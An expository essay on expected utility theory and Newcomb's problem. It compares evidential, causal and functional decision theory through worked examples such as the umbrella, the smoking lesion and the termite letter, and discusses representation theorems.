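# Whether maximising utility requires a decision theory, and the apparent contradiction at the point of decision

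## Expected utility, predictors and Newcomb's problem

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. According to the theory, an agent should choose the act whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighted by probability. Economists use it to explain the demand for insurance, and many philosophers take it as an account of what rational choice is. Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about a choice that somebody has already predicted. Philosophers have argued about it since 1969 because two lines of reasoning that both seem sensible lead to opposite choices.

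Thoma's *Decision Theory* traces the idea of averaging over outcomes to letters about gambling between Pascal and Fermat in 1654, in which the quantity to average was money. Nicolas Bernoulli described a game that shows the problem with averaging money. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, and every tail before the first head doubles the prize. A game that ends on toss *n* has probability 1/2ⁿ and pays 2ⁿ dollars, so each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the average, and the average is infinite. Yet most people would pay only a small sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed averaging utility instead, which is what the money is worth to the player. Each extra dollar tends to add less utility as the player gets richer.

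### The parts of a decision

An *act* is an option open to the agent. A *state* is a way the world might be, outside the agent's control, that helps determine how each act turns out. An *outcome* is what results from a given act in a given state, and its description has to include everything the agent cares about. *Utility* is a number representing how much the agent wants an outcome. It need not measure money or selfish pleasure, since an agent can also care about a stranger's welfare. *Credence* is the agent's degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and her credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive states add up to 1.

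A woman leaving the house is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.3. She dislikes carrying an umbrella, but she dislikes getting soaked much more.

| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 70 | 80 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 100 |

To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by her credence in the state that leads to it, and adds up the results:

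EU(carry) = 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 80 = 77

EU(leave) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70

So she should carry it, although it will probably stay dry and she will probably wish she had left it behind. With these utilities, the two acts have equal expected utility when her credence in rain is 2/9, or about 0.22, and below that she should leave it. Expected utility is a probability-weighted average, just as the expected roll of a die is 3.5. The word "expected" is therefore a little misleading, since none of her possible outcomes is worth exactly 77.

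An unlikely outcome can determine which option has the higher expected utility if it is bad enough. The course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a forager who is 80 per cent confident that a mushroom is a delicacy and 20 per cent confident that it is a death cap. If a good meal has a utility of 1, going hungry −1 and death −100, eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, compared with −1 for going hungry.

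If one act has a better outcome than another in every state, it *dominates* the other, and the agent can choose between them without using her credences. The dominating act also has the higher expected utility, because both acts' utilities are averaged with the same weights and its utility is higher in every state.

The weights do have to be the same for each act, though. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student deciding whether to study for an exam uses "I will pass" and "I won't pass" as the states. Not studying looks better in both states, since passing after some fun beats passing without it, and the same goes for failing. By that reasoning nobody should ever study. The reasoning fails because studying affects whether the student passes. The states in a decision table must be independent of the acts, so a sound table would use states such as "I will pass only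 if I study" and "I will pass either way". The exact meaning of "independent" doesn't matter in the umbrella example, but the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on it.

### What the representation theorems establish

An agent could follow a rule other than averaging, such as picking the act whose worst outcome is least bad. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rejects that rule using the example of a farmer whose hundred sheep will die without an antidote. The antidote fails for one sheep in a thousand, so the whole flock could die even if treated. The worst case is therefore the same either way, and the rule gives the farmer no reason to treat the sheep. Rejecting this rule does not establish averaging, however, and the general case for averaging rests on results called representation theorems.

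A representation theorem is a proof that, if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, then some assignment of numbers makes her preferences match expected utility exactly: she prefers one option to another just when its expected utility is higher. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published one of the first in 1944. The options in their theorem are *lotteries*, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Their conditions, in outline, are these:

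- The agent can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- Her ranking does not go in circles: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and some third lottery C to a coin toss between B and C, since the C half is common to both.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

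Any agent who meets the conditions can be described as maximising the expected value of a utility function. This function is fixed except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The sizes of two differences in utility can therefore be compared, but calling one outcome twice as good as another is meaningless.

In 1954 Leonard Savage went further by deriving both an agent's utilities and her credences from her ranking of acts alone, so the probabilities no longer have to be given in advance. Each act yields a definite outcome in every state. The derivation requires some strong assumptions. For example, the agent must have preferences about acts that lead to the same outcome whatever happens. Thoma points out that these include an act that makes her very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

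*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* rates these theorems as the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility. Thoma is more guarded, because the theorems show that an agent with orderly preferences *can* be represented as a maximiser. The agent might also be represented in some other way, and the numbers might not match what she really believes and wants. Many decision theorists accept this and treat utilities as a convenient summary of preferences, so that the instruction to maximise requires preferences to be coherent. Others think utility measures a real strength of desire. On their view, an agent can follow the instruction by working out the expected utility of each option from what she wants and believes, then choosing the option with the highest.

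Neither theorem covers the whole of a decision. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that each option already comes with a lottery. That is harmless at a roulette table, where the wheel fixes the odds of every bet. Elsewhere the agent has to work out which lottery comes with which act, and the theorem includes no method for doing so. Savage's framework has a related limit because it gives each state a single credence, whichever act the agent is considering. As Thoma notes, Savage therefore required the agent to first describe the states so that her acts make no difference to how likely they are.

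### Two boxes and a predictor

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California, devised Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from Martin David Kruskal, a friend of Newcomb's in Princeton's astrophysics department. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), this was at a cocktail party that Nozick later called the most consequential he had been to. Nozick wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which drew so many replies that the *Journal of Philosophy* wrote of "Newcombmania". Schmidtz and Wright (2008) record in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that he returned to the problem in 1974 and 1993.

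In Newcomb's problem, a player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. (In Nozick's original both were opaque, but the player knew about the $1,000.) The player may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take both. The player knows all of this except the forecast.

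| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick stipulated that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor foresees that the player will let a coin or some other random event decide, so the player cannot avoid the problem by randomising. He also made the predictor almost certainly right, not infallible, so the outcomes in the top-right and bottom-left cells are possible.

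The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. Almost everyone who took only the opaque box got $1,000,000, while almost everyone who took both got $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. The player has no reason to think she is an exception. If she takes only the opaque box, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it and put the million inside, so on this argument she should give up the extra $1,000.

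The argument for taking both boxes is that the player's choice does not change what is in them. The predictor made the forecast yesterday and will not touch the boxes again, so the million is either already there or not. Taking both gets the player $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not, a gain of $1,000 in either case. In Slate's version, the boxes have glass backs and the player's wife sits on the far side of the table, where she can see what is in them. Whatever she sees, she will hope that her husband takes both.

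This second argument is dominance reasoning, which can be trusted only where the states are independent of the acts. Here they are causally independent, since nothing the player does now can change what is in the box, but not evidentially independent, since a bystander who learned that she had taken one box would become much more confident that it was full. The weather is independent of carrying an umbrella in both senses, because carrying it neither affects the weather nor, for someone who has already seen the forecast, reveals anything about it. An exam result depends on studying in both senses. The rival decision theories disagree about which kind of independence matters.

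Problems with the same structure as Newcomb's can arise without a predictor. Thoma mentions medical cases in which a single underlying condition causes both a disease and a habit of behaviour. The behaviour is then evidence of the disease but doesn't cause it, much as taking both boxes is evidence of an empty box but doesn't empty it. A predictor also doesn't need exotic powers to do fairly well. When Martin Gardner presented the problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, the readers who wrote in favoured one box by about five to two, and Slate observes that anyone could have reached 70 per cent accuracy with that crowd by predicting "one box" every time. Slate's writer would take both boxes against a predictor who relied on statistics like these, but probably only one against a genie.

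### How philosophers divide

Nozick reported in 1969 that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split nearly evenly over what it was, and many on each side thought the other side was being silly. He at first weakly favoured taking both boxes, and by the 1990s held that the arguments for one box and for two both deserve some weight. Newcomb would have taken one box.

Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In the latest PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, conducted in late 2020, all 1,785 respondents were asked about it. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that 714 of them skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Of the other 1,071, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 31 per cent gave some other answer (the figures overlap slightly because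 respondents could endorse more than one). Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73 per cent favoured two boxes and 21 per cent favoured one, the choice that Gardner's readers preferred. That is a small group, and its agreement might come from a better grasp of the arguments or from shared training.

These people can all agree about the money, the predictor's record and the aim of getting as much as possible. So "maximise expected utility" may not be enough to settle what the player should do. She may also need a decision theory, a complete rule that takes her beliefs, utilities and options and picks out the rational choices. Such a rule may have to specify what she should suppose about the opaque box when she considers an act she may not perform.

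Weighing the acts also raises a puzzle. Suppose the player is sure that the predictor has predicted her choice correctly, or can work out for herself what she is going to do. To choose rationally, she still has to ask what would happen if she did the opposite, which she believes she won't do. Can a maximiser reason about that other act without contradicting what she already believes?

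## Why the instruction to maximise leaves the choice open

To compare her options, an agent has to consider acts that she will not end up performing. The formula for expected utility has a place for the result:

EU(a) = Σ P(o, supposing a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an act, *o* is one of its possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of *o*, and Σ means adding up the products for all the outcomes. P(o, supposing a) is the probability the agent assigns to *o*, supposing that she performs *a*.

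The formula deals with the student who reasoned that studying was wasted effort. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a later chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, assigns numbers to her case. She is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she doesn't. Passing has a utility of 1 if she studied and 5 if she had fun. Failing has a utility of −8 if she studied and −2 if she had fun.

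EU(study) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

EU(don't study) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

So she should study. The exact meaning of "supposing" makes no difference here, because studying raises her chance of passing and is also evidence that she will pass.

Elsewhere it makes a large difference. The same chapter compares two ways of supposing that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who supposes that it really did have them, and keeps the rest of what she knows, will conclude that something stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage. Someone with the same knowledge of the war who instead asks what would have happened if Germany had built them will conclude that Hitler would probably have used them.

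The instruction to maximise expected utility doesn't specify what an agent holds fixed and what she lets vary when she considers an act, so she also needs a *supposition rule* that does.

### Three ways to fill the blank

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) fills the blank with ordinary conditional probability:

P(o, supposing a) = P(o | a)

This is the probability the agent would give the outcome if she learned that she performs the act. It equals her credence that the act and the outcome both happen, divided by her credence that the act happens, so it is undefined if she is certain that she won't perform the act. Anything that the act is evidence about can vary, including past events.

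*Causal decision theory* (CDT) uses what the act would bring about. One common way of writing this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

P(o, supposing a) = P(o | do(a))

The agent starts with a diagram of what causes what. She sets the act to *a*, follows the arrows that lead out of it, and recalculates the probability of everything she reaches. Everything else keeps its earlier probability, including the causes of the act.

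A more recent rule, *functional decision theory* (FDT), comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure, a fixed function that turns beliefs and goals into an act. She considers what would be different if that procedure had a different output:

P(o, supposing a) = P(o | do(the procedure outputs a))

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one giving a different answer while the other still showed 7336. An accurate predictor is like the second calculator, because it has worked out what the agent's procedure will produce. So when an FDT agent imagines a different output, she also imagines a different prediction. She can do this without believing that her choice sends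 a signal into the past, but she has to reason about an output that her procedure could not produce, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for that.

The three rules give the same answer whenever everything correlated with the act is also caused by it. This is true of most everyday decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella or study for an exam. Huttegger notes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that EDT and CDT become incompatible whenever an agent's causal and evidential beliefs differ.

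### Newcomb's problem under each rule

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever option the player takes, and the player currently thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. She then has the following credences.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| She takes both boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

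An EDT agent uses the row for each act to calculate the probability that the opaque box is full, given that act. Given that she takes one box, the probability is 0.495 ÷ 0.5 = 0.99. Given that she takes both, it is 0.005 ÷ 0.5 = 0.01.

EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A CDT agent uses the bottom row for both acts, because her choice doesn't affect what is in the box. If her credence that the box is full is *f*, then:

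EU(one box) = f × $1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = f × $1,001,000 + (1 − f) × $1,000 = f × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever *f* is. With the credences in the table, the two options are worth $501,000 and $500,000. If she is nearly sure that the predictor expected her to take both, so that *f* is 0.01, they are worth $11,000 and $10,000.

An FDT agent gets the same figures as the EDT agent, $990,000 and $11,000, but she reasons from the output of her decision procedure. If it outputs "one box", the predictor has almost certainly foreseen this and filled the box. If it outputs "both boxes", the predictor has almost certainly left the box empty.

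All three agents can accept every number in the table and still not all make the same choice, so the disagreement can't come from their credences.

The predictor doesn't have to be very good for EDT to favour one box. If its accuracy is *q*, an EDT agent takes one box when

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the condition holds when *q* is greater than 1,001,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 50.05%. The predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss, because the possible prize is a thousand times larger than the sum the player gives up. FDT has the same threshold if the accuracy comes from working out what the player's procedure will do. A predictor who did equally well by looking at players' ages would give an FDT agent no reason to leave the $1,000.

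CDT has no such threshold. Even if the prediction is certain to be right, causal theorists recommend taking both boxes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, because a player who takes one box and finds the million would have done better by taking both. A CDT agent should take one box, though, if her credence that her choice determines what is in the box, even by an unknown mechanism, is above 1 in 1,000. She is then giving up $1,000 for more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of making $1,000,000 appear. Similarly, Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence, and only one if they couldn't rule it out.

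The 50.05% figure also depends on what "right 99% of the time" means. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with the observation that a predictor can be right about 90% of the people it expects to take one box even if fewer than 90% of the people who take one box find it full. Imagine ten million players, of whom the predictor expects only 100 to take one box. It is right about 99 of them. It expects the other 9,999,900 to take both, and is right about 99% of those too, so 99,999 of them take one. That makes 100,098 one-boxers, of whom only 99 find a million dollars. On average they win about $989, while the players who take both win slightly over $1,000. An EDT agent who considered herself a typical player in this population would take both boxes, although the predictor is right 99% of the time overall.

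EDT's recommendation depends on how much likelier the box is to be full given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, derives the general condition that EDT recommends one-boxing when the difference between those two probabilities exceeds the small prize divided by the large one, here 0.001. If the predictor has the same accuracy *q* for both kinds of player, the difference is 2*q* − 1, so *q* must exceed 50.05%, as before.

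### How the choice of states can hide the decision

In the umbrella example, the agent drew up a table of states, gave each state one probability, and averaged. If she does the same in Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on which states she writes down, so the method still leaves her with a choice. The usual states are "full" and "empty", but Schmidtz and Wright also consider a table in which the predictor is either right or wrong.

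| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

This describes the same game with the same four outcomes. If the states are "right" and "wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, taking one box has an expected utility of $990,000 and taking both has an expected utility of $11,000. If the states are "full" and "empty", taking both boxes has an expected utility $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever the probabilities. Both calculations are arithmetically correct.

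Savage's requirement that the states not depend on the acts doesn't settle which table to use, because each table meets it in a different sense. "Full" and "empty" are causally but not evidentially independent of the choice, while "right" and "wrong" are evidentially but not causally independent of it. The probability of "right" is 0.99 whichever option the player takes, but if the box is full, she makes the predictor right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses this distinction to define the two theories. Requiring the states to be evidentially independent of the acts gives EDT, and requiring them to be causally independent gives CDT.

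In the 1960s Richard Jeffrey removed the need for independent states by letting a state's probability vary with the act. His version used conditional probabilities, which makes it a form of EDT. Both tables now give expected values of $990,000 and $11,000, because the probability of "full" is 0.99 in one row and 0.01 in the other.

The same repair works for CDT. Let the states again be "right" and "wrong", and let *f* be a CDT agent's credence that the box is full. She reasons that the predictor would be right with probability *f* if she took one box, and with probability 1 − *f* if she took both. Her expected utilities are *f* × $1,000,000 for one box and (1 − *f*) × $1,000 + *f* × $1,001,000 for both, so taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, as before. Once an agent has a supposition rule, her choice of states no longer affects the result. Without one, she can choose between EDT and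 CDT without realising it, just by choosing the states for her decision table.

### The smoking lesion

In Newcomb's problem EDT and FDT agree. A second standard case puts FDT on the side of CDT. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion, which some people are born with, causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. (Tobacco companies promoted a story like this in the 1950s, with a gene in place of the lesion.) An agent who knows all this enjoys smoking a little and wants very much not to have cancer. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives these utilities:

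| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

Her probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Under EDT:

EU(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

EU(don't smoke) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

So an EDT agent gives up smoking, even though she is sure that smoking is harmless. A CDT agent uses the same probability of cancer for both acts. If it is 0.5, smoking has an expected utility of −4 and not smoking −5, and smoking is better by 1 at every other probability too. An FDT agent also smokes. Whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on a model of her decision procedure, so she has no reason to think she would be free of it if the procedure had a different output.

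Many people who would take one box find it absurd to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Defenders of EDT reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices that she wants to smoke already has the bad news, and she learns nothing more by lighting a cigarette. Once she takes the desire into account, her probability of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, so EDT permits her to smoke.

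This is a good reply to the smoking case as people usually tell it, and Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept it. They call the problem badly confused and would like philosophers to drop it, because it requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires. They prefer a case that the tickle defence doesn't apply to. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true, forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000, and sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she would pay, or it has termites and she wouldn't. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

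Given the letter, an agent who pays has no termites and loses $1,000, while one who doesn't pay has termites and loses $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays. Knowing her own desires doesn't change this, because the correlation between paying and having no termites comes from the rule for sending the letter. A CDT agent keeps the money because paying doesn't remove termites. An FDT agent also keeps it, because if her procedure outputs "pay", she is just as likely to have termites and loses $1,000 whenever she doesn't have them.

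The reason for a correlation can matter to FDT in a more ordinary case as well. Two prisoners each have to confess or stay silent. Each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. One prisoner is 80 per cent confident that her partner will choose as she does. Counting each year as −1, EDT assigns −2.4 to silence and −4 to confessing, so an EDT agent stays silent. A CDT agent confesses, because that saves her at least a year whatever her partner does. An FDT agent's choice depends on why she and her partner are likely to choose alike. She should stay silent if her partner is likely to go through the same reasoning, but confess if the two only resemble each other statistically.

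### Averages that depend on how people choose

Sjölander also uses the smoking case, and argues that much of the confusion in this debate comes from loose definitions. To remedy this, Sjölander proposes a *structural equation model*, which statisticians use to study causes. Each variable has one equation, which calculates its value from its direct causes and a random term for everything else that affects it. An agent is a particular set of values for the random terms.

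Sjölander uses this model to distinguish two averages. One is E(U | A = a), the average utility of the people who in fact perform act *a*. The other is E(U(a)), the average utility if something from outside made everyone perform *a*. To find the second, one deletes the equation for the act and replaces the act with *a* in the other equations. An EDT agent chooses the act with the higher E(U | A = a), and a CDT agent chooses the act with the higher E(U(a)), each according to her own beliefs about the population.

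For Newcomb's problem, the equation for winnings is U = xA + z(1 − Y). Here *x* is the small prize and *z* the large one, A is 1 if the player takes both boxes and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the predictor expected her to take both and 0 otherwise. The causal argument for taking both boxes is that A doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so intervening to change A from 0 to 1 leaves Y unchanged and adds *x* to the winnings.

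Under these definitions, EDT also looks odd, because an EDT agent chooses by the average utility of the people who perform each act, but that average isn't fixed until people have chosen. Sjölander admits to a "touch of circularity" and resolves it by separating the agent's beliefs from the facts. The agent's estimate of the average exists before she acts and helps to cause her act. The real average is fixed later and may match the estimate.

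That removes the circle in time, but the figure EDT needs still depends on how people make decisions. In Sjölander's smoking model, anyone who follows EDT or CDT acts on her beliefs about the averages, and the model assumes that the lesion doesn't affect those beliefs. The lesion can therefore affect who smokes only if some people follow neither theory. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that gave them a reason not to smoke would disappear. There would also be no smokers' outcomes to average. The 0.8 and 0.2 in the smoking example must therefore come from people who decide differently from the agent using those figures.

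CDT doesn't have this difficulty, because what would happen to someone if she smoked doesn't depend on how many other people smoke. But it needs a causal diagram, which can't always be worked out from records of who smoked and who fell ill.

Sjölander then proposes another rule, *personal decision theory*, in which each agent chooses the act that would give her the most utility, rather than the act with the best population average. Suppose smoking would be good for 60 per cent of people and bad for the rest. CDT agents who used the correct population average would all smoke, while agents who correctly applied the personal rule would smoke only if it would be good for them. Sjölander suspects that some authors have always meant this rule by CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the personal rule also leads to taking both boxes.

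### One formula shared by rival theories

James Joyce showed in 1999 that the representation theorems don't settle this dispute. He proved a theorem general enough to cover both EDT and CDT. Which one results depends on how the probabilities in the formula are interpreted, and the shared conditions favour neither interpretation. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Joyce says that decision theories differ over "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", not over what is valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT fits the same theorem. If they are right, an agent could satisfy every condition the three theories share and still not know how many boxes to take.

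The supposition rule is distinct from two other things that people also call decision theory. One is the rule for scoring a gamble once its probabilities are settled, such as expected utility or picking the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The other is the relation between plans and later choices, such as whether an agent should stick to a plan after she learns something new.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the need for a supposition rule. A cautious player might square the probability of winning the million before multiplying it by the prize. With the probabilities from EDT or FDT, one box then scores 0.99² × 1,000,000 = 980,100 and both boxes score 1,000 + 0.01² × 1,000,000 = 1,100, so she still takes one. With the probabilities from CDT, both boxes still score 1,000 more, so she takes both. The scoring rule can still affect the choice, however. A player who looks only at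 the worst outcome will take both boxes under any of the three theories, because the worst outcome is then $1,000 instead of zero.

### Whether one reading is simply the correct one

Someone might reply that the formula leaves nothing to fill in, because "expected utility" already has a correct meaning and defenders of rival theories misuse the term. Supporters of both CDT and EDT have said something like this.

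On the causal side, Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978 distinguished an act's "value", or how welcome the news of it would be, from its "utility", or how well it would achieve the agent's goals. They argued that only the second is genuine expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a 2022 argument by Andrew Bacon that only CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, which Bacon takes to be the basic quantity for guiding action. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes the related argument that an agent averages over outcomes because she doesn't know which act is best in light of all the facts. In Newcomb's problem she does know, because anyone who could see inside the boxes, like the wife behind the glass-backed ones, would advise taking both. An average that favours one box therefore fails to serve its purpose.

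The evidentialist argument starts from desirability. In Jeffrey's theory, any proposition has a utility, or desirability, which is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. With a 99% accurate predictor, the utility of "I take one box" is $990,000 and the utility of "I take both boxes" is $11,000. EDT then amounts to choosing the most desirable act available, while a causal theorist has to accept the strange-sounding claim that a rational agent sometimes picks an act she finds less desirable than another she could have chosen.

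But a causal theorist can deny that this kind of desirability should guide choice. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also reject EDT, describe an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If she learned that she was going to take the $1, she might infer that she had a good reason, such as a man nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. Learning this would be good news, but taking the $1 would not be a good idea if no such man was there.

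Dominance can't serve as a neutral test either. Taking both boxes dominates if the agent compares the acts while holding the prediction fixed, which is the causal supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that FDT has its own version of dominance, which holds fixed the link between the prediction and the output of the agent's procedure. By that standard, switching from one box to both makes the agent worse off.

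Ordinary English isn't much help either. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether Gibbard and Harper are right about how people use "if I had". Someone who insists on eight hours' sleep can truly say that if she had got up at six instead of eight, she would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. Here, supposing a different morning changes what would have happened the night before. But the article doesn't press the point, because Gibbard and Harper are free to stipulate what their conditional means. That seems right, and an evidentialist is equally free to stipulate. Defining "expected utility" settles what the phrase refers to without establishing that a rational agent ought to maximise it, and anyone who argues that she ought to is defending a decision theory.

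Anyone with a settled view can give the reply, but it doesn't show that a maximiser can do without a theory, because their theory determines what they mean by "expected". For example, an agent who is sure that the causal reading is correct can tell herself to maximise expected utility and know that she means following CDT.

Even then she still has to choose, because CDT comes in several versions. Gallow compares them in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Gibbard and Harper weight each outcome by the agent's credence that it would result if she performed the act. This works if there is always a fact about which outcome would result, but there may be no such fact about a coin that nobody tosses. Gallow imagines an agent who is offered a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and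 "I would lose $100" are both false. The agent gives each a credence of zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero and the theory permits her to take it. David Lewis's version uses the agent's credences about what the *chances* would be if she acted. It gives the bet an expected utility of −$99.50, so she turns it down.

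## Maximising without calculating or naming a theory

Most people who carry an umbrella on the right days have never heard of a supposition rule. So whether a maximiser needs a decision theory depends on what "needing" one means. It could mean any of these:

- Some theory describes the choices she makes.
- She works out what to do by applying a theory.
- She believes that a particular theory is correct.
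- There is a theory by which she or anyone else can judge her choices.

Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, similarly says that people use decision theory to guide their own actions, while theorists use it to assess decision makers and to predict and explain what they do. An agent might need a theory for one of these purposes but not for another.

### Choosing as if by calculation

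An agent whose preferences meet the conditions of a representation theorem need not have calculated anything. According to Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, on a reading still common in economics, anyone whose choices are orderly enough is a maximiser, whatever goes on in her head.

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object that being representable as a maximiser is different from being one. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, then swaps his credences and utilities for Moriarty's while keeping his old preferences. The theorem still assigns him the old numbers, but they no longer describe what he believes or wants, and he is no longer maximising.

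Other numbers would also fit the same preferences. A theorem of this kind shows that only one set of *probabilities* fits, but an agent's degrees of belief might not behave like probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of replacing each probability *p* with

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2

This keeps everything in the same order, since a higher *p* always gives a higher f(p). The woman with the umbrella had a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in no rain. On the new scale these become about −0.57 and 1.33. If she also combines beliefs with utilities in an unusual way, converting each number *x* back into the weight 1 − 1/(x + 2), she will make exactly the same choices as before. We therefore can't tell from her choices which of the two descriptions is true of her.

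People often don't fit the expected utility description. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. A defender of the description could add a special love of grocery bargains to the shoppers' utilities. But if every impulse and habit counts as part of what somebody wants, the claim that people maximise utility becomes trivial.

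An agent can look like a maximiser without being one, which also weakens the theorems as a source of advice. The usual argument is that an agent's preferences ought to meet the conditions, that anyone who meets them is a maximiser, and that she therefore ought to maximise. The theorems support only a weaker second step, that anyone who meets the conditions *can be represented* as a maximiser. Meacham and Weisberg imagine a man called Jones who wants nothing more than to drink the glass of whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. If rationality requires only that some possible maximiser would have acted as he did, Jones has done nothing wrong, because a puritan with different desires would have poured it away too.

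A defender of the argument could settle for the weaker conclusion that people ought to act *as if* they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only repeats the argument's first premise, that preferences ought to meet the conditions.

A record of choices may also fail to reveal the agent's supposition rule. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem might be following EDT or FDT. She might also be following CDT, which recommends one box if her credence that her choice affects what is in the box is above 1 in 1,000. Some theory will probably fit whatever she does, so it is easy to have a decision theory in the descriptive sense, but this doesn't help a player who is still deciding.

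### The cost of working it out

Expected utility theory can be a *standard* for which choices are right without being a *procedure* for making them. A driver who brakes for a child in the road meets the standard without calculating expected utilities. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, goes further, arguing that if calculating has some disutility, it never seems to meet the standard.

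In the umbrella example, carrying the umbrella had an expected utility of 77 and leaving it at home had 70. Suppose that working this out costs the woman 2 units of utility in time and bother. She now has three options: carry the umbrella, leave it, or calculate and then do whatever the calculation favours. Let *r* be her probability that the calculation will favour carrying it. Then:

EU(calculate) = r × 77 + (1 − r) × 70 − 2

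This is at most 75, so calculating is worse than simply picking up the umbrella. The same is true with other numbers, because a weighted average of two expected utilities can't be greater than the larger of them, and calculating itself uses up some utility.

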